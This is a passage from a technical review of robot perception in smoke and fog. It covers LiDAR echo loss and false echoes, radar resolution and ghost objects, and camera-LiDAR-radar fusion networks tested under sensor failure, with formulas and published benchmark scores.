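That may not hold for other fires. The team's low-cost camera could measure only up to 192.5 °C, so the software used an assumed flame temperature of 1,200 °C. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a flame 10% hotter on that scale would radiate 46% more than the software calculates. The method also assumes one compact fire and leaves out heat carried by moving air, which matters on a windy slope.

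The biggest gap for forest use is the handling of smoke, which Wagner and colleagues leave to future work. The thermal camera might still detect a fire's heat through smoke, but the robot locates the fire with stereo cameras that use visible light. If smoke hides the flames from those cameras, the robot may be able to determine the fire's direction but not its distance.

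## LiDAR and radar in smoke and fog

A single thermal camera can show a person behind smoke but doesn't measure the distance to them. LiDAR and radar measure distance directly by sending out a signal and picking up its echo. Smoke and fog weaken a LiDAR's laser light on the way out and back, and also scatter some of it straight back to the sensor, where it can register as a solid object. Radar waves pass through almost unchanged, but radar's resolution is so coarse that it can miss or misplace people even in clear air.

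### A laser pulse out and back

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds and times the echo. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 267 nanoseconds comes from an object 40 m away. If the whole beam lands on the object, the strength of the echo is

P = C·ρ·exp(−2βd) / d².

C depends on the laser and the receiver, ρ is the share of the light that the object reflects, and β and d mean the same as in the fog formula for cameras. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. Dividing by d² accounts for how the reflected light spreads on its way back.

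The loss is the same as for a camera that relies on its own lamp, so in the 100 m fog a trunk at 40 m returns 9% of its clear-air echo. This assumes fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light. *Light Transmission in Fog* measured near-infrared extinction at less than 1.25 times the visible value in all but the densest fog. The last column of the table uses 1.25 times as a pessimistic case.

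| Distance | Echo left, same extinction as visible light | Echo left, 1.25 times the extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 47% |
| 20 m | 30% | 22% |
| 40 m | 9% | 5% |
| 100 m | 0.2% | 0.06% |

Fog weakens 905 and 1,550 nm lasers almost equally, so *Light Transmission in Fog* advises against choosing between them on the basis of fog. However, a 1,550 nm laser can emit at least 20 times as much power as a 905 nm laser without endangering people's eyes.

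The extra power extends range less in fog than in clear air. Suppose a 905 nm LiDAR can just detect a trunk at 40 m in the 100 m fog. With 20 times the power, the formula gives a limit of about 71 m, or 66 m if extinction at 1,550 nm is 10% higher. In clear air, the same increase would multiply the range by about 4.5. More power also strengthens the fog's echo by the same factor, so it doesn't make the trunk easier to tell from the fog.

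In smoke far from the fire, a 1,550 nm LiDAR should lose less light than a 905 nm one because the particles are much smaller than either wavelength. Coarse ash beside the flames should shrink this advantage.

### Echoes from the smoke itself

Smoke and fog reflect little light, but the part of a cloud nearest the sensor can still produce a strong echo because it is so close. Light returning from fog 2 m away spreads over an area 400 times smaller than light returning from a trunk at 40 m, and it loses far less to extinction. For equal reflectivity, these two effects together make the echo from the nearby fog about 3,900 times stronger in the 100 m fog. A layer of fog that reflects a thousandth as much light as the trunk can therefore produce a stronger echo. The difference is somewhat smaller in real sensors, because their optics often collect less light from the first few metres.

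Many robots map their surroundings as a grid. For each echo, the software marks the cell at that distance as occupied and the cells in front of it as free, and leaves the cells behind it unknown. If a plume 3 m ahead returns enough echoes, the map shows a wall there and the robot stops or turns away. If no echo comes back, the software must treat that direction as either open or unknown. Treating it as open works in a field, where a beam aimed at the sky never returns, but in smoke it can erase a person from the map.

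Nearby smoke also makes LiDARs that count single photons miss later echoes, because each counting element needs a short recovery time after every detection. If light from the smoke has just triggered most of the elements, few are ready when light arrives from an object behind the smoke. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its fog simulator because extinction alone doesn't account for all the echoes that such a sensor loses.

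False echoes can also lead a neural network to report objects that don't exist. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) added fog to a driving simulator and ran PV-RCNN, a network that detects objects in LiDAR points. As the fog thickened, the network's detection range shrank, and it eventually reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car. False points appeared most often in open directions, so a forest robot might record more of them along a track or across a clearing than towards a dense stand of trees.

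Real smoke has a similar effect on LiDAR points. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a ground robot driving outdoors among smoke generators. The smoke hid large parts of the LiDAR's view and made its measurements less accurate in areas that weren't fully blocked.

### How far LiDAR reaches in fog

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) is an early comparison of how much range four 905 nm LiDARs lose in fog. The tests took place in the French fog facility where the ADASKY thermal cameras were later tested. A helper carried 50 cm square boards away from the sensors until the last LiDAR point on each board disappeared. When the optical range was below 40 m, even a board that reflected 90% of the light disappeared well before 25 m. At 25 m in 40 m fog, the formula predicts an echo 2.4% as strong as in clear air.

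These distances are probably optimistic for a forest, because the boards always faced the sensor, moisture made them shiny, and bark and dark clothing reflect less than 90% of the light. However, the sensors are now old models, and a slow machine can operate safely with a much shorter range than a car. A machine moving at 1.5 m per second takes more than 16 seconds to cover 25 m, so that range would be adequate if the LiDAR also detected a person in dark clothing that far away.

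Changing the sensor's settings helped only a little. Higher laser power extended the range, and a higher noise threshold removed false points but could also remove real ones. One LiDAR, when set to adjust its power automatically, used level 5 of 7 on average, even in fog. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog kept its software from raising the power further.

One of the four sensors, the Ibeo LUX HD, was a version of the LUX made for combine harvesters, which work in thick dust. Its modified lens and tinted cover reduced false points near the sensor but cut its maximum rated range from 200 to 120 m, a reasonable trade-off for a slow farm or forestry machine.

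### What a second or third echo can recover

A single LiDAR pulse can produce several echoes, because smoke, a branch and the ground may each reflect part of the light. Many LiDARs let the user choose whether to keep the first, strongest or last echo, and some report two or three per pulse.

Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared these settings on an autonomous dump truck. In dust, the strongest echo often came from the cloud near the truck, so the cloud dominated the picture. The last echo showed more of the ground and objects behind the cloud. In the fog benchmark, the last echo also matched the clear-air scene better than the strongest, but using multiple echoes and adjusting the noise thresholds together added only a few metres of range.

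Ikeda and colleagues measured how often the object's echo is among the strongest. They used a LiDAR that stores the full waveform (the number of photons in each nanosecond) before reducing it to points. They parked one to three vehicles in a car park, 10 to 20 m from the sensor, and released machine fog in front of them. To find where each object's echo should be, they compared the foggy waveforms with clear ones from the same positions.

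In moderate fog, which left 40 to 70% of the vehicle's clear-air signal, the vehicle produced the strongest echo for only 26% of the beams aimed at it. Its echo was among the two strongest for 53% of the beams and among the three strongest for 66%. In the hardest conditions, where less than 40% of the signal remained, its echo was among the two strongest for 26% and among the three strongest for 35%, so a LiDAR that reports three echoes would have missed the vehicle on about two-thirds of the beams.

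That is a large loss for fairly modest extinction. Even the uniform 100 m fog would reduce an object's signal to 40% at 15 m. The fog's position probably matters as much as its density, because the machine fog formed local clouds that produced their own echoes. This may also explain why extra echoes helped so little in the fog benchmark. They help when the object's echo is weaker than the cloud's but still above the noise, and in dense, uniform fog the object's echo often falls below the noise.

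Keeping only the last echo can erase thin objects in a forest, even in clear air. If a beam clips a thin branch and continues to a trunk behind it, the last echo records the trunk and the branch is lost. The edge of a person's arm can be lost in the same way. Storing both the first and last echoes avoids this, but the software then has to classify which first echoes came from smoke.

### Filters that delete smoke, and sometimes people

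Point filters are designed to separate dust points from the rest of a scan. According to Otsuki and colleagues, dust points usually have low intensity, are scattered in space and don't persist from one scan to the next. Checking each point's neighbours takes a lot of computing time, so the team filtered by intensity.

Some LiDARs correct intensity for distance so that a surface gets a similar value near or far. This correction lowers the intensity value of nearby dust, even when the dust produces the strongest echo. In the truck's data, points with an intensity of 1 or less were mostly dust or ground seen through dust, while cones and a mannequin behind the cloud had higher values.

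The software first flags low-intensity points separately for each LiDAR, because intensity values from different models aren't comparable. It keeps the flagged points while it estimates where the ground is, since removing them earlier would make the estimate unstable. It then deletes the flagged points above the ground before object detection begins.

This keeps the filter from deleting the ground, but it doesn't protect a person. Smoke thick enough to make the ground look like dust can also make someone in dark clothing look like dust, and the filter would delete their points because they lie above the ground. Otsuki and colleagues show the filter keeping the mannequin in one scene, which doesn't establish how often it would keep a real person.

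Filters that delete isolated points are particularly risky for thin branches. One of the LiDARs in the fog benchmark had scan lines a third to half a degree apart, which is 12 to 17 cm at a distance of 20 m. An upright branch 3 cm thick would get about one point per scan line. A filter that requires several neighbours within 10 cm would delete the whole branch, even though all its points were correct.

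A robot could instead keep LiDAR points from weak echoes and give them less weight. *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* (2016), a thesis from Virginia Tech, separates greatly weakened echoes from the rest and uses a different error model for each group. Echoes from a person behind smoke then remain in the data as weak evidence.

### How a radar measures distance, speed and angle

Vehicle radars usually transmit at 77 to 79 GHz, according to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. The wavelength, about 3.9 mm, is so much larger than smoke and fog particles that the particles scatter almost none of the signal. Fog droplets absorb a little of its energy, but the loss over tens of metres is negligible.

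Many of these radars send a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar measures the difference f between the two, and the distance is

R = c·f / (2S),

where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. If a chirp climbs 1.5 GHz in 50 microseconds, an object 40 m away produces a difference of 8 megahertz. The range of frequencies B that the chirp covers determines how well the radar separates objects at different distances. The smallest separation is c/(2B), which is 10 cm in this example.

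The radar measures speed by comparing successive chirps. An object approaching at 1 m per second moves only 0.05 mm between chirps 50 microseconds apart, but this shifts the phase of the returning wave by about 9 degrees. The method measures only radial speed, the speed directly towards or away from the radar. A person walking across the radar's view has a radial speed close to zero.

The radar measures an object's angle by comparing the phase of the returning wave at several antennas. A wave from one side reaches the nearer antenna first, and the delay depends on the direction. A horizontal row of antennas gives the horizontal angle. A 4D imaging radar also has antennas at different heights, so it measures vertical angle as well as range, horizontal angle and radial speed.

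Radar measures angle much more coarsely than distance. A simple radar's angular resolution, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna array. For an array 10 cm wide, that is 2.2 degrees, or about 1.6 m at a distance of 40 m. Two people at that distance and a metre apart would appear as one object if they had the same speed relative to the radar. A LiDAR with beams 0.1 degrees apart places a point every 7 cm at that distance.

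### Few points, mirrored objects and weak echoes

In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) mounted a LiDAR and six small radars on a wheeled robot and drove it through a tunnel. In clear air, the LiDAR points traced the tunnel walls, while the radar points were too sparse to show any recognizable structure. Smoke severely degraded the LiDAR but did not affect the radar, whose points remained sparse and flickered from one moment to the next.

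Radar can also show objects where there are none. Many surfaces that are rough at a laser's wavelength are smooth at a radar wavelength of 4 mm, so they reflect radar waves like mirrors. Suppose a person stands 5 m in front of the radar, and a smooth wall runs parallel to the line of sight 3 m to one side. A wave that bounces off the wall on the way out and on the way back makes a second person appear 7.8 m away, behind the wall. Possenti and colleagues list such ghost objects among the causes of false obstacles. In clear air, a LiDAR could show that the second person appears behind a wall, but it may not be able to do so in thick smoke.

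Radar can miss real objects that return too weak an echo. Dry wood, plastic and cloth let part of the wave through, and a smooth metal panel set at an angle can reflect nearly all of it away from the radar. Dirt and water on the radar's cover weaken every echo, according to Possenti and colleagues. A forestry machine's radar that works well through a dust cloud may therefore work badly with wet mud on its housing.

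### Tests in fire smoke

Starr and Lattimer (2014) compared eleven navigation sensors, including two LiDARs, a radar, two infrared cameras and two sonars, in smoke from real fires. They ran small-scale tests in dense smoke below 100 °C, with visibility under 1 m, and in thin smoke above 250 °C, with visibility over 5 m. Radar and the infrared cameras did best in both conditions.

In tests in a smoke-filled room and hallway, LiDAR distances to objects became unreliable once visibility fell below 4 m. Radar measured the distances to within 1%, and a pair of infrared cameras to within 10%, however thick the smoke was. The radar result is for measuring distance, which is much easier than recognizing what an object is.

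Smoke machines are a questionable substitute for fire in such tests. Ladstädter (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, reports that cold smoke could not reproduce a real fire because it is a different substance and spreads differently. Moist fog and dry, hot smoke also have very different properties for a laser scanner, although recording several echoes per pulse helps in both. The tunnel and car park experiments with artificial smoke or fog are therefore better evidence of how LiDAR fails than of the smoke density at which it would fail in a forest fire.

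### Neural networks on LiDAR and radar data

The largest comparison in real fog uses *K-Radar* (2022), a collection of driving scenes recorded with 4D radar, LiDAR and cameras. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compiles the published scores of networks tested on it. The table gives average precision in percent for 3D boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3.

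| Network | Sensor | Normal weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 52.3 | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | LiDAR | 69.9 | 71.8 | 52.6 |

In fog, the radar network outscored the older LiDAR network, PointPillars, but scored 19 points lower than a newer one, VoxelNeXt. The scores therefore only partly support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that radar outperforms LiDAR in fog. VoxelNeXt also scored slightly higher in fog than in normal weather, probably because the foggy scenes were easier, as in the road camera tests. The scores are sorted by type of weather rather than by visibility, and the fog may often have been too thin to hide nearby vehicles from a LiDAR. Radar's more consistent scores are an advantage, but *ESAFusion* (2026) notes that radar-only detectors generally score below LiDAR-based ones because radar points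 are sparse and noisy.

In a test more relevant to forest machines, *4D Radar Semantic Segmentation of People in Field Conditions* (2024), Skog, Kotlyar and colleagues used radar to look for people in dust, smoke and water spray. They recorded data from vehicles in a mine, a large car wash, an industrial tent and a wooded area. Their software turned each set of radar points into five flat maps, such as height against distance and horizontal angle against speed. A network processed five successive sets and marked the outline of any person as a camera would see it.

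The best network reached an IoU of 61%, a precision of 84% and a recall of 69%. These figures are calculated over pixels, so the network found 69% of the pixels that showed people, not necessarily 69% of the people. In the tent, IoU was 58% in clear air and 55% in dust. Skog and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot's motion and the number and distance of the people, and conclude that dust had little effect.

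The network failed more often for people lying on the ground, who are probably the most important for a search robot to find. Their echoes are about as strong as those from the soil, and the radar's angular resolution is too coarse to separate the two. People who keep still are also harder to find, because their radial speed matches that of their surroundings. The network did worse when the vehicle was moving, partly because most of the training data came from a stationary vehicle.

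The labels limit what the test could measure. A second network, trained on about 4,900 hand-labelled images, drew the reference outlines automatically from thermal images. In the car wash, a wall of spray hid people from the thermal camera but not from the radar. A person behind the spray would have no label, so a correct radar detection would count as a false one.

Skog and colleagues also left out stretches of recording without people, so the precision is a poor measure of how often a machine would stop for a false detection in an empty forest. They recorded in both smoke and woodland but published no separate score for either.

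## Combining sensors to detect objects

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, so one sensor can make up for what another misses. For example, smoke that hides a person from a colour camera may barely affect a thermal camera, and a radar can measure the distance to something it can't identify. Fusion can also make detection worse. Some fused networks detect nothing once the LiDAR fails, even though their cameras still work. Nearly all the measurements come from road vehicles and drones, and in most of them the researchers simulated the fog or the fault.

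### Joining raw data, features or detections

Early fusion combines the raw data from different sensors before a detector processes it. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, using a colour camera and a thermal camera to detect drones. They warped each pair of images into alignment so that each pixel could hold colour and thermal values for the same point. Their YOLOv8 detector accepted only three values per pixel, so they kept red and green and replaced blue with the thermal value. The detector then produced a single set of bounding boxes.

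If smoke washes out the red and green values, the detector still processes them along with the good thermal value. It will probably work only if its training included similar images.

Early fusion also depends on good alignment. Two cameras mounted 10 cm apart record a nearby object at slightly different positions. In pictures 640 pixels wide from 60-degree lenses, the shift is about 11 pixels at 5 m and 1 pixel at 40 m. Aligning the pictures for distant objects therefore leaves a person 5 m away about 10 pixels out of place. According to *LER-YOLO* (2026), a misalignment of a few pixels is enough to separate the visible and infrared traces of a tiny drone.

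Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and joins the finished boxes. De Zan and colleagues merged two boxes if their centres were less than 50 pixels apart. The horizontal position of the merged box is

x = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂) / (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two confidence scores, and the vertical position follows the same rule. The merged box takes the larger width, the larger height and the higher confidence. A box without a partner stays as it is.

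When one camera stops producing usable images, the rule therefore keeps the other camera's boxes, but it also keeps every false box. The 50-pixel limit can also cause errors. With the same 60-degree lens, 50 pixels span 3.6 m at 40 m. If the colour detector finds only one person at that distance and the thermal detector finds only another person 3 m away, the rule merges the two detections into one box between them.

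On 400 aligned pairs, early fusion reached an mAP50 of 75.7% and a recall of 83%, compared with 72% and 77% for late fusion. Late fusion also needed about twice as much computation. Because every pair was aligned, the comparison favoured early fusion and didn't measure how well late fusion tolerates misalignment.

Feature fusion combines sensor data partway through a network. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes how BEVFusion, a network for cars, does this on a shared bird's-eye grid, a map of the ground seen from above. One branch turns each camera picture into features and estimates, for every pixel, the probability of each of several distances. It then spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If a pixel has a 70% probability of lying at 10 m and 30% at 12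 m, the cell at 10 m gets 70% of its feature strength.

A second branch divides the LiDAR points into small 3D blocks and computes features for each block. Each branch sums its features over height, producing two grids of the same ground. The network stacks the grids, runs further layers over them and outputs 3D boxes. Because those layers process both grids together, a corrupted LiDAR grid can spoil a detection that the camera features alone would support.

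### What a second sensor can add

Suppose a camera misses 30% of people and a LiDAR misses 40%. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of people, so a system that accepts detections from either sensor finds 88%. If the LiDAR misses everyone the camera misses, the system still misses 30% and the LiDAR adds no detections.

Most real pairs probably lie between these cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

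P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.6 gives 25%, so the second sensor removes only about a sixth of the camera's misses. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations close to 0.6 between the errors of image classifiers, even when the networks had different designs and separate training data. Giving the networks different views of 3D digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but didn't remove it. These were small academic tasks, so 0.6 isn't an estimate for a camera and a LiDAR, but the results show that building two systems separately doesn't guarantee independent errors.

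Fog also correlates the sensors' failures because it makes both miss more people. Suppose the camera misses 10% of people in clear air and 50% in fog, while the LiDAR misses 20% and 60%. If the robot meets half the people in each condition, the average miss rates are 30% for the camera and 40% for the LiDAR. Even if the failures are independent within each condition, both sensors miss 2% of people in clear air and 30% in fog, an average of 16%. Multiplying the average miss rates gives 12%, which is slightly too low overall and far too low in fog.

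Cameras and LiDARs can both miss objects in dense fog, as the tests with reflective boards showed for LiDAR. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more optimistic about combining the two, and argues that fog makes cameras miss objects but makes LiDARs detect objects that aren't there. A camera and a radar make a better pair, since bad weather mainly affects the camera and irrelevant metal objects mainly affect the radar. Among trees, a single trunk can still hide a person from several sensors at once.

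Accepting either sensor's detections also adds false alarms. If the camera raises a false alarm in 5% of frames and the LiDAR independently does so in 10%, the combined system raises false alarms in 14.5% of frames. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces that to 0.5% at most, but the system then misses 58% of people, because it misses anyone that either sensor misses. Accepting either sensor's detections is safer around people, but the machine gets little work done if it stops whenever it encounters smoke.

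Testing would also take far fewer cases if the sensors failed independently. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test cases without a miss. With two independent sensors, each has to miss fewer than one in 100, and showing that takes about 370 cases per sensor by the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use. If the sensors tend to miss the same people, those 740 cases are much weaker evidence that the combined system meets the one-in-10,000 target.

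This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to a network that merges its inputs. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that combining camera, radar and LiDAR data in one channel provides redundancy but not independence. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that one sensor's failure doesn't affect the other's detections, but in feature fusion it may.

### How much BEVFusion depends on its LiDAR

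Kumar and colleagues measured how well BEVFusion works, without retraining it, when it loses part of its input. They used nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR. To simulate obstructed sensors, they blurred parts of each picture in the shape of real dirt patches and deleted randomly chosen LiDAR points. To calculate mAP, nuScenes uses the distance on the ground between the detected and true centres instead of IoU, with limits from 0.5 to 4 m for a correct detection.

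Blurring the camera images cut mAP from 35.6% to 20.9% when the network used only cameras. When the network also had intact LiDAR data, mAP fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%. The table shows the effect of deleting LiDAR points.

| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR alone | LiDAR with clear cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| 60% | 56.9% | 64.0% |
| 80% | 48.1% | 59.1% |
| 90% | 34.1% | 50.1% |

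Adding cameras raised mAP by about 4 points when the LiDAR data was intact and 16 when 90% of the LiDAR points had been deleted. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on LiDAR than on cameras. Their comparison can't prove this by itself, because they blurred only part of the pictures but deleted up to 90% of the LiDAR points. Random deletion is also milder than fog in one respect, because it leaves accurate points at every distance, whereas fog removes distant points first and adds false ones nearby.

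*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) supports this conclusion with tests that removed each sensor entirely. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to 56.2% without the cameras and to 0.0% without the LiDAR. A camera-only detector scored 32.6% on the same scenes, so the images still contained useful information. Without the cameras, BEVFusion also did worse than its LiDAR-only version, which scored 64.7% in the study by Kumar and colleagues. After a sensor fails, a robot would be better off with a separate detector for the remaining sensor.

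Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to training. LiDAR gives such precise positions that the network learns to depend on it and doesn't learn to detect objects from camera features alone. An empty LiDAR grid is also unlike anything in the training data, so the later layers produce meaningless results.

### Networks that can lose a sensor

Removing a sensor at random during training worked badly as the only remedy for BEVFusion. The retrained network reached 12.1% mAP without LiDAR, but its mAP with both sensors working dropped from 66.9% to 56.1%.

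Grace-BEV, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps two sets of camera features. One uses LiDAR measurements to place the features on the grid, and the other estimates distance from the pictures alone. A small component called a router calculates a weight α between 0 and 1 from the LiDAR features and mixes the two sets:

camera grid = α·(LiDAR-guided features) + (1 − α)·(picture-only features).

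A second component then scales the individual camera and LiDAR features up or down before the network joins them. Zhang and colleagues trained the camera-only branch first. They then trained the whole system with both sensors in half the cases, only cameras in a quarter and only LiDAR in a quarter.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the separation further in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. Their network, MoME, has three decoders, which turn features into boxes around objects. One uses only camera features, another only LiDAR features, and the third both. A router uses the features around each possible object's position to choose one decoder for that object. The network can therefore use the camera in one direction and the LiDAR in another, which suits patchy smoke.

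The table gives the mAP figures that Zhang and colleagues report. Park and colleagues' own figures for MoME are one to two points higher.

| Network | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| BEVFusion, trained with random sensor loss | 56.1% | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% |
| MoME | 70.3% | 40.6% | 61.4% |

Both designs recover much of the loss without lowering the score in normal conditions. In Grace-BEV, the separately trained camera branch accounts for most of the recovery when the LiDAR fails. With α fixed at zero, so that the system always used the camera-only features, it still scored 31.6% without LiDAR, and the router added only 1.2 points. The router helped more when the cameras failed, raising the score from 49.8% with α fixed at zero to 63.6%.

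MoME also shows why a robot shouldn't choose between detectors by confidence alone. When Park and colleagues ran all three decoders and selected boxes by confidence, mAP in normal conditions was only 33.4%. They had trained the decoders separately, so a score of 0.8 from one wasn't equivalent to 0.8 from another. The same problem can affect late fusion, which weights boxes by confidence.

A router has more trouble with fog than with a missing sensor. When LiDAR data was missing, MoME's router sent 92% of possible objects to the camera decoder. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94% in clear air. It had trained only on complete sensor failures, which is apparently why it rarely switched to a single-sensor decoder in fog. MoME still scored slightly higher in that fog than CMT, the network it extends (67.9% versus 66.3%), but switching can explain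 little of the difference. On real night-time scenes, the two were almost equal, at 43.0% and 42.8%.

Grace-BEV improved more clearly in simulated fog that affected both sensors. At the densest of five levels, it scored 55.4%, compared with 50.0% for BEVFusion. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) takes a related approach, using a reliability score for each sensor to shift weight between them.

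Thick smoke may resemble the simulated snow in these tests more than the simulated fog, because the snow degraded the camera images and added false LiDAR points. At the second-highest snow level, BEVFusion scored 7.0% and Grace-BEV 12.1%. CenterPoint, an older and simpler network that uses only LiDAR, scored 11.9%, so it beat BEVFusion with less data. At the highest level, all three scored below 3%. Reweighting the inputs can't help much when both are bad, which is a strong reason to add a radar or a thermal camera to a robot that works in smoke.

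### Radar as a backup for the camera

To label radar points automatically in street recordings from the RaDelft collection, Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels*, used radar to fill gaps in a camera's output. One network assigned a class to every pixel of the camera picture, and another did the same for a picture built from radar distances. They kept the camera's class for each pixel unless it was "background" and the radar network had found something, in which case they used the radar's class. Each radar point then took the class of the pixel at its position.

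Hu and colleagues added four levels of artificial fog to the pictures and left the radar data unchanged, which is reasonable because fog hardly affects radar. The table shows the detection rates for points on vehicles and for points on people and cyclists. The optical ranges assume that β is measured per metre.

| β | Optical range | Vehicles, camera | Vehicles, with radar | People and cyclists, camera | People and cyclists, with radar |
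|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 m | 56.6% | 55.5% | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| 0.04 | 75 m | 56.4% | 55.8% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.08 | 38 m | 54.4% | 55.4% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| 0.15 | 20 m | 46.3% | 52.3% | 5.9% | 32.9% |

In the two lighter fogs, adding radar to the camera slightly lowered detection rates. It also raised the false-alarm rate for people and cyclists from 0.012% to 0.021%, because radar's coarse picture added errors where the camera was already right. In the densest fog, the camera alone missed nearly all people and cyclists, and adding radar raised their detection rate to 32.9%. Radar alone achieved 33.0%, so the camera contributed almost nothing to detecting them. For vehicles, the combination had a higher detection rate (52.3%) than the camera (46.3%) or radar (35.7%) alone.

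Hu and colleagues conclude that the weight given to radar should depend on visibility. Their fixed rule also has a weakness that could matter more in a forest than on a street. Radar can override the camera network's "background" label, but not its "scenario objects" label, which covers things such as street furniture. If fog caused the camera network to label a person as a bush, presumably a scenario object, the rule would keep the wrong label even if the radar network had found the person.

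The test covered only 150 frames and objects within 50 m. The radar network apparently trained on later frames from the same recording, so it may do worse in a new place.

### Calibration and timing errors

Every form of fusion requires knowing where each sensor points and when it took its measurement. A pointing error of one degree misplaces an object 40 m away by 70 cm, which is more than the width of a person and about 10 pixels in the 640-pixel picture used above. A forestry machine shakes its sensor mounts all day, so its calibration could drift by this much without any single event to warn the operator.

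Timing errors have a similar effect. If a machine turns at 20 degrees per second and its LiDAR data arrive a tenth of a second late, the camera and LiDAR positions differ by 2 degrees, or 1.4 m at a distance of 40 m. Late fusion could then report the same person twice. In feature fusion, the person's camera and LiDAR features would fall in different grid cells.

Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion and Grace-BEV with rotation errors of 1 to 5 degrees, combined with shifts of 10 to 50 cm, and with delays of one to three frames. Grace-BEV scored higher at every level, but this doesn't mean it corrects the error. According to Possenti and colleagues, reweighting features can't remove a spatial offset, and each sensor seems to work normally when checked separately. They recommend monitoring whether the sensors agree, and checking timestamps and frame order.

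Their study sorts the faults of cameras, LiDARs and radars into five classes according to cause:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A LiDAR's laser weakens with age |
| Environmental | Fog scatters light, or mud covers a radar |
| Calibration | Vibration turns a sensor on its mount |
| Software | A sensor delivers an old frame |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses |

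Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit that adds such faults to recorded data. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar), most with four levels of severity. A user can make a fault last for a run of frames or worsen gradually, and the toolkit records which frames it altered and how. It can delay camera and LiDAR data by up to 0.8 seconds and radar data by up to 2 seconds, in which time a person walking at 1.5 m per second covers 3 m.

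Such a toolkit would let engineers test a fused detector against hundreds of faults without damaging a sensor. It is less useful for predicting how often a machine will fail in a real forest, because Possenti and colleagues haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors or real bad weather. They also demonstrate the faults only on single frames and don't measure how much any detector's performance drops. Redundancy doesn't cover failures that affect the camera and the LiDAR at the same time, as a smoke plume can. Because the toolkit processes each sensor's data separately, a user has to schedule matching faults in both to simulate such a failure.

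### Thermal cameras and real smoke

The drone study by De Zan and colleagues shows how much a thermal camera adds to a colour camera in clear air. On 100 validation pictures, recall was 91.7% with colour alone, 80.8% with thermal alone and 94.6% with the red, green and thermal combination. The main benefit of the combination was better-fitting boxes, since mAP50 rose by less than one point over colour alone but the stricter mAP (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) rose from 48.8% to 56.2%.

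Fusion didn't always help. PIAFusion, an existing network that blends the two pictures into one before detection, had a recall of 76.4%, lower than either camera alone. In outdoor trials, confidence also dropped when the drone flew in front of trees, and summer heat added noise to the thermal pictures, both problems that a forest robot would face.

*Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* uses a simpler method that blends colour and thermal images for drone searches. Blending made people easier to see in shadow and behind sparse vegetation. This improvement was judged by eye, so it doesn't show how many more people a detector would find. The scenes also contained no smoke.

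There is little evidence on how well combined sensors work in smoke. *Real-time Human Detection in Fire Scenarios using Infrared and Thermal Imaging Fusion* (2023) describes a system that combines features from an infrared and a thermal camera to detect people during search and rescue. The paper demonstrates the system in dense smoke on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and concludes that combining features can improve detection in these conditions. However, both cameras record infrared radiation, so flames or hot smoke could interfere with both at once.

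A wider set of sensors would reduce that risk. *VULCAN* (2026), a design for teams of robots in burning buildings, combines a colour and depth camera, a thermal camera and a radar. It estimates smoke density from the depth readings and the loss of quality in the colour image. It then merges the camera and radar points and deletes isolated ones as noise. Because radar points are sparse, this could remove a person whom only the radar has detected. *AF-RLIO* also combined radar and LiDAR successfully in tests in real outdoor smoke, but its purpose was to track the robot's own position.

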